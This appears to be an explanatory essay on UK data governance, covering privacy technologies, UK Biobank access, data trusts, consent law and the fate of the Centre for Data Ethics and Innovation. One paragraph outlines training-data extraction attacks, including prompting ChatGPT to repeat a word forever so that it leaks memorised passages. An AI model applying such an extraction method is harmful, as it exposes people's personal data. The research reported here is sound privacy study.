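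Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted. A hospital can encrypt its records and send them to an outside company, which analyses them without being able to read them and returns an encrypted answer that only the hospital can unlock. This protects the records from the company, but it doesn't stop someone who sees the unlocked answer from working out something private from it. Calculating on encrypted data is also much slower than ordinary computing.

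The Royal Society returned to these methods in *Protecting privacy in practice* (2019) and *From privacy to partnership* (2023), which described shortages of expertise and standards as obstacles to their use. The US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to the 2020 census, but with an ε of 19.61 for the tables used to draw electoral districts, a far weaker guarantee than in the hospital example. Homomorphic encryption has had narrower uses. Apple, for example, uses it to recognise landmarks in people's photos without seeing the photos.

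A trained model can leak data too. UK Biobank's committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. Developers can reduce this risk by using differential privacy during training. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained this way from the start. Google found that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Progress has been slower in health research, where the committee listed differential privacy and homomorphic encryption as measures for further research in June 2026, nine years after the working group discussed them.

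### Company data and data trusts

The working group made no recommendation on company data, but a government-commissioned review of the AI industry did in October 2017. The review, by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti, called for government and industry to develop "data trusts", repeatable terms and arrangements that organisations could use to share data fairly and safely. A small company would then not have to negotiate every agreement from scratch.

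The Open Data Institute ran three data trust pilots with the government's Office for AI and reported on them in April 2019. One, with the Greater London Authority and the borough of Greenwich, considered data on energy use and parking. The others dealt with the illegal wildlife trade and food waste. The Institute found demand for independent stewardship of shared data and redefined a data trust as a legal structure that provides it. The pilots produced designs and advice but no working trust, and the lawyers involved concluded that ordinary trust law was poorly suited to data trusts.

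Neil Lawrence, a member of the working group, and the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix developed a different version of the idea, in which people pool their rights over their own data and appoint trustees to bargain for them. This gives individuals more power, whereas Hall and Pesenti mainly wanted to make data sharing easier for organisations. A Cambridge initiative began supporting three pilots in 2022, including one for GP records. Neither version has become a normal way for companies to share data in the UK, and the pilots gave companies with valuable data little new reason to take part.

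### Health data access in late 2026

UK Biobank planned to reopen its platform in stages from September 2026. According to its *UKB-RAP*, researchers would at first be unable to take any results away. Staff would then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027, though the Oversight Committee's more detailed timetable puts the full system in April to June 2027. Manual checking at full scale would need more than 80 staff. UK Biobank will readmit only institutions that have met their obligations, including deleting old data, which gives it some leverage over those that have ignored its reminders.

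The September date slipped. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that an outside security firm had approved the platform by 22 October, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for official permission. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, refers to the dataset "reopening" and lists an update on the stages.

The delay also affects GP records. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reported in February that the government had approved researchers' access to the volunteers' coded GP data, with NHS England legally liable for it. UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had already agreed that researchers could not use this data on the platform until output checks were in place. They had identified the weakness before the sellers exploited it, but applied the stricter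 rule only to the new data.

In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, its guidance on access to genetic data. The guidance centres on the "Five Safes", a framework that covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs, as the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* explains. But UK Biobank had followed the Five Safes for years, counting a contract as a safe setting and a review of publications as a check on outputs. The framework will prevent another leak only if the government insists on stricter tests.

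Even when a platform is secure, someone still has to decide whether a project should have the data at all. Researchers used a secure NHS England environment to train Foresight, an AI model that predicts patients' future health, on de-identified records of 57 million people. NHS England paused the project in 2025 after GPs' representatives objected that practices had supplied the data for Covid-19 research.

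The government's main plan for simplifying access is the Health Data Research Service, which it and the Wellcome Trust announced in April 2025 with up to £600 million in funding. The Service is meant to give researchers a single point of access to national health datasets, so they no longer have to apply to each data holder separately. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, objects that the Service has funding for only five years. That worry is reasonable because UK Biobank took 12 years to stop routinely sending out copies of its data, and is still trying to get confirmation that researchers have deleted the old ones.

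## Consent, data governance and a body to oversee it

UK Biobank's volunteers at least knew they were joining a research project, whereas people who download an app usually just tick a box to accept its terms. The working group doubted that this kind of agreement could justify everything machine learning might do with people's data.

### The case against relying on consent

Up to 33% of people claim they usually read the terms and conditions of websites, but judging by server records, only 1% do. The Royal Society group cited these figures to show that much consent is not informed. Reading terms properly takes understanding, time and energy, and few people have enough of all three to do it for every service they use.

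Even people who read the terms carefully can't foresee later uses of their data. In November 2016 the insurer Admiral announced a plan to analyse the Facebook posts and Likes of customers aged 17 to 21 for clues about how safely they would drive. Facebook blocked the plan. A teenager who had liked a page years earlier could hardly have expected that it might affect the price of their car insurance.

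The group also argued that people who talk about "my data" overlook how much of the value comes from combining many people's records. A system learns almost nothing from one patient's record but may learn to recognise a disease from a hundred thousand. This argument is weaker, because a patient whose record adds little to the total may still have good reasons to keep it private. A better argument is that one person's consent affects other people, since a model trained on volunteers' Facebook Likes also works on people who would have refused. The group only touched on this when it suggested that privacy might be a "collective good".

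The figures on reading terms come from websites, so they are poor evidence about medical research, where a nurse may spend half an hour going through a consent form with a patient.

### The survey and the public dialogues

Ipsos MORI surveyed a representative sample of 978 people for the Society. Only 3% felt they knew a great deal or a fair amount about machine learning, so most answers were first reactions. Members of the public then met members of the working group at events in Birmingham, Huddersfield, London and Oxford, where they discussed uses of the technology in eight fields, including healthcare, policing, marketing and art.

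Participants were largely neutral about the technology and judged each use separately. They wanted to know what its users intended, who would benefit, and whether machine learning was necessary. Most wanted a human involved in decisions with major consequences, but nobody thought one was needed for film recommendations. The group also reported that about 60% of people could be classed as "data pragmatists", whose concern about privacy depends on the circumstances.

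The format may have exaggerated this pattern, since people discussing a series of case studies are likely to give case-by-case answers. But if the pattern is even roughly right, it creates a problem for consent. Pragmatists can't give a considered answer until they know who will use the data and why, and when data is reused, that may be years after they signed the form.

### Broad consent for research

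The group nevertheless advised researchers to seek "the broadest consents that are ethically acceptable", provided that participants accept them too. Suppose a woman gives blood for a diabetes study, and her consent form limits the use of her data to diabetes. If another team wanted to use the study's data ten years later to predict kidney disease, it would have to trace all the participants and ask them again, though some would have moved or died. Other forms rule out commercial use, which the group thought was increasingly difficult to separate from academic research, because academics work with companies and start their own, as Donnelly had.

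This advice seems to contradict the group's criticism of consent. If people can't foresee how others will use their data, asking them to agree to more uses makes their consent less informed. The two positions are consistent only if broad consent means that the woman agrees to let a committee decide on later uses within stated limits. She can understand that arrangement without being able to predict what the committee will approve. Her protection then depends on how well the committee works, and the leaks from UK Biobank show how much can go wrong after approval. The group never set out this argument, although its advice depends on it.

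Parliament has since given broad consent a clearer legal basis in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The change took effect on 5 February 2026. People can now validly consent to an area of scientific research even if the researchers can't yet fully identify their purposes. The researchers must follow recognised ethical standards and, where their purposes allow, let people agree to only part of the research. An explanatory passage in the older European rules said much the same but wasn't binding.

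According to the explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, research can count as scientific whoever funds it, and even if it is commercial. This largely removes the distinction that the group found hard to draw. The definition also contains no general test of who benefits, which mattered to people in the dialogues. The Act does add a chapter of research safeguards to the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. For example, researchers may not use personal data in a way that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress.

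The change has a limited practical effect because universities and NHS bodies usually rely on their public duties rather than consent as their basis for research under data protection law, even when they ask participants to sign a consent form for ethical reasons.

### Governing data but not machine learning

The group separated questions about data from questions about trained systems. The questions about data include who may use a dataset, for what purpose, and whether they may combine it with another. Those about systems include whether a system is safe, whether anyone can explain its decisions, and who is responsible when it fails. The group wanted a new framework for data. It opposed one for machine learning as a whole, for three reasons:

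- Machine learning algorithms are just computer programs, and it would be "odd, unwieldy, and intrusive" to govern every use of programming.
- Most uses are uncontroversial, such as saving energy or recommending products to shoppers.
- The hard questions depend on context, so existing transport, medical and financial regulators are better placed to answer them.

The group gave the example of a lender that wants to use a dataset to make mortgage decisions. A data governance body should check that this use meets the relevant standards. If it does, the group thought it should not matter to that body whether the lender uses a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of simple questions, or a neural network, which combines many learned weights.

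This separation doesn't hold for every algorithm. Another method, called nearest neighbours, compares each new applicant with the most similar past ones. It needs the past applicants' records to work, so a lender that sold the system to another company would hand over the records too. A small decision tree, by contrast, might contain only a few thresholds, such as an income of £30,000. Whether the lender should have permission to share the system therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

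Neural networks can also retain records. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 1,800 passages generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that more than 600 were copied word for word from its training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. Two years later, Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced other text, and for about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data. These experiments show that permission to train on a dataset can amount to permission to publish parts of it. They don't show that a typical mortgage model would leak its records, since language models are far larger and produce text.

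In discussing fairness, the group imagined an algorithm that learns that older borrowers are more likely to default and gives them lower scores, which society might regard as age discrimination. Removing age from the data might not solve the problem because, as with the Facebook Likes, other details can reveal it. Address, occupation and parents' birthplaces may similarly reveal a person's race. A body that approves the data in advance can't know which substitutes the algorithm will find, so somebody also has to examine the trained system. The group left that to the financial regulator, which is reasonable for a mortgage lender.

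The group's argument from context is much weaker for general-purpose models. A bank can use a language model to write to borrowers, while a hospital uses the same model to summarise patients' notes. The financial regulator can supervise the bank, but it has no obvious authority over the developer, whose choice of training data affects both uses. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, developers usually built a system for one task, so it would be unfair to blame the group for not predicting the change.

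### The British and European approaches

British governments have largely followed the group's advice. A 2023 white paper on AI set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors, and the UK has no general AI law. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests advanced models with their developers' voluntary cooperation.

The European Union chose a general law, the AI Act of 2024, which bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, and places few or no duties on most others, such as spam filters. This weakens two of the group's objections, since a general law need not regulate every program or burden harmless ones. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The rules for them cover both the quality of the training data and the behaviour of the finished system, which the group had wanted to keep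 apart. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had duties, including publishing a summary of the content they used for training.

The EU has found its law hard to put into practice. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The UK's approach avoids some of this difficulty because a financial regulator already understands lending and has powers over lenders. The approach works less well for the developer of a model that lenders, hospitals and schools all use.

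### The data governance report

The Royal Society and the British Academy set out their plans for the new framework in *Data management and use: Governance in the 21st century*, published on 29 June 2017. Co-chair Ottoline Leyser had led the core group that wrote the machine learning project's terms of reference, and her fellow co-chair, Genevra Richardson, had reviewed that project's draft report.

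According to the Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017), the academies thought existing laws and institutions provided much of what was needed, but found clear gaps and too many organisations working in isolation. One of their examples was care.data, an abandoned plan to let the NHS and some outside bodies analyse GP records. Silicon UK's *Royal Society: UK 'Needs' New Data Protection Watchdog* quotes the academies, who attributed its failure partly to poor communication, legal complications and "unrealistic expectations" about anonymisation.

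The academies proposed an overarching principle, that data governance should promote human flourishing, and four more specific ones. Systems of data governance should:

- protect individual and collective rights and interests;
- make sure that people settle trade-offs openly, include those affected and answer for the results;
- look for good practice and learn from what has worked and what has failed;
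- enhance existing democratic governance.

Davis (2018), in *The importance of governance in today's data driven world*, explained on behalf of the British Academy that "flourishing" was deliberately broad and was meant to remind people in a dispute that data exists to serve society. This settles very little. In the care.data dispute, researchers could have appealed to the flourishing of future patients, and opponents to that of people who wanted their records kept private. The principle on trade-offs is more useful because it requires officials to have that argument in public before they collect the records. Irene Ng, of the HAT Foundation, which promotes personal control of data, made the more basic objection that individuals should decide whether they want to flourish, rather than have another body decide for them.

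The academies also wanted an independent stewardship body to make sure that someone carried out three functions. The first was to "anticipate, monitor and evaluate", which might mean noticing insurers' interest in social media before they used it to set prices. The second was to build good practices and set standards. The third was to "clarify, enforce and remedy", so that people had somewhere to settle disputes and obtain redress.

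The body would leave this work to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the courts and the health sector's own watchdogs. The British Academy and Royal Society later explained that it should mainly recommend action to others, and carry out a function itself only if nobody else could. They wanted it to be independent of government and industry, closely connected to the public, expert across disciplines, and durable enough to earn trust. They also wanted it to be "tightly coupled to decision processes" and to focus on the UK while having international influence.

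### Doubts about a new body

In October 2017 the academies held a seminar on what such a body should do first. The papers in the British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use* raise several doubts about the plan. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society wanted the ICO to take on the regulatory work, because this would save time and money and strengthen an existing regulator. The more reflective work could go to a convention on data ethics that the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, was planning. Kieron O'Hara of Southampton University warned that a body with legal functions would usurp the role of the courts and the ICO, and that one that ruled on moral questions would overlap with Parliament. Jackie Hunter of the drug discovery company BenevolentBio thought that a stewardship body could help researchers obtain data, but that a bureaucratic one "could completely stifle innovation".

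The seminar discussion also produced the best argument for a new body. Data protection law stops applying once data is properly anonymised, but companies may still use it in ways that affect whole communities. There was also no body to coordinate the various regulators. Shah's plan could have dealt with the first problem if Parliament had widened the ICO's remit, but the ICO would have found it awkward to oversee a system it was part of.

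Participants admired the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which had helped make progress in IVF possible despite strong public feelings. But the academies proposed a body with much less power than that authority, which licenses clinics and can stop them from operating.

### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in its budget of 22 November 2017, less than five months after the academies' report. Davis called the £9 million Centre "in part a direct response" to their recommendation, but the idea was older. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had called for a council of data ethics in 2016, and the Conservative Party had promised a data use and ethics commission in its manifesto of May 2017. Davis's main worry was that the Centre would become a talking shop that produced one-off reports on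 abstract issues.

In 2018 the government consulted on the Centre's permanent role. It proposed three functions much like those in the academies' report, except that "clarify, enforce and remedy" had become "advise on the need for action". The British Academy and Royal Society did not object to this change, and they supported the government's plan to give the Centre a basis in law but no regulatory powers, because organisations might be reluctant to talk to a regulator. If other regulators ignored the Centre, Parliament could later oblige them to consult it. The academies also wanted more emphasis on public dialogue, and expected longer-term questions to go to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in which both were partners.

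Parliament never gave the Centre a basis in law. It was still part of the culture department at the end of the 2022–23 financial year, according to a minister's written answer copied in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which the Centre later became, says the department also announced the appointments to the Centre's advisory board.

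The Centre reviewed online targeting and bias in algorithmic decisions, and helped develop a standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. For its regular survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, it interviewed 4,000 members of the public and another 200 adults with little or no access to digital services. The survey provided some of the public engagement that the academies had asked for, but it couldn't replace discussion with the public.

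The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), whose independence had always been limited, became less independent when the government closed its advisory board in September 2023 and renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024. The announcement, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, described it as a directorate supporting the science department's mission, which included economic growth. The minister Ian Murray later insisted that the new name had not changed its remit, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). Even so, a unit whose job is to promote technology adoption is badly placed to advise against it.

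The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit lasted less than a year under its new name. In January 2025 it announced, in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology*, that its work would move into the Government Digital Service and the AI Opportunities Unit. According to another of Murray's answers, in Parallel Parliament, the Digital Service took over the work on algorithmic transparency, privacy-enhancing technologies and responsible use in the public sector. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department itself. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports that other departments divided up its responsibilities and that the AI minister moved to the Cabinet Office.

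The academies had asked for a body that was both independent of government and close to its decisions. The Centre was close to those decisions, which helped its work on transparency. But no Act of Parliament had created it, so ministers could rename it and break it up without a vote. Shah's preference for the ICO looks better in hindsight, since its powers come from legislation. The ICO and three other regulators now coordinate some of their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, though none of them is responsible for data governance as a whole.
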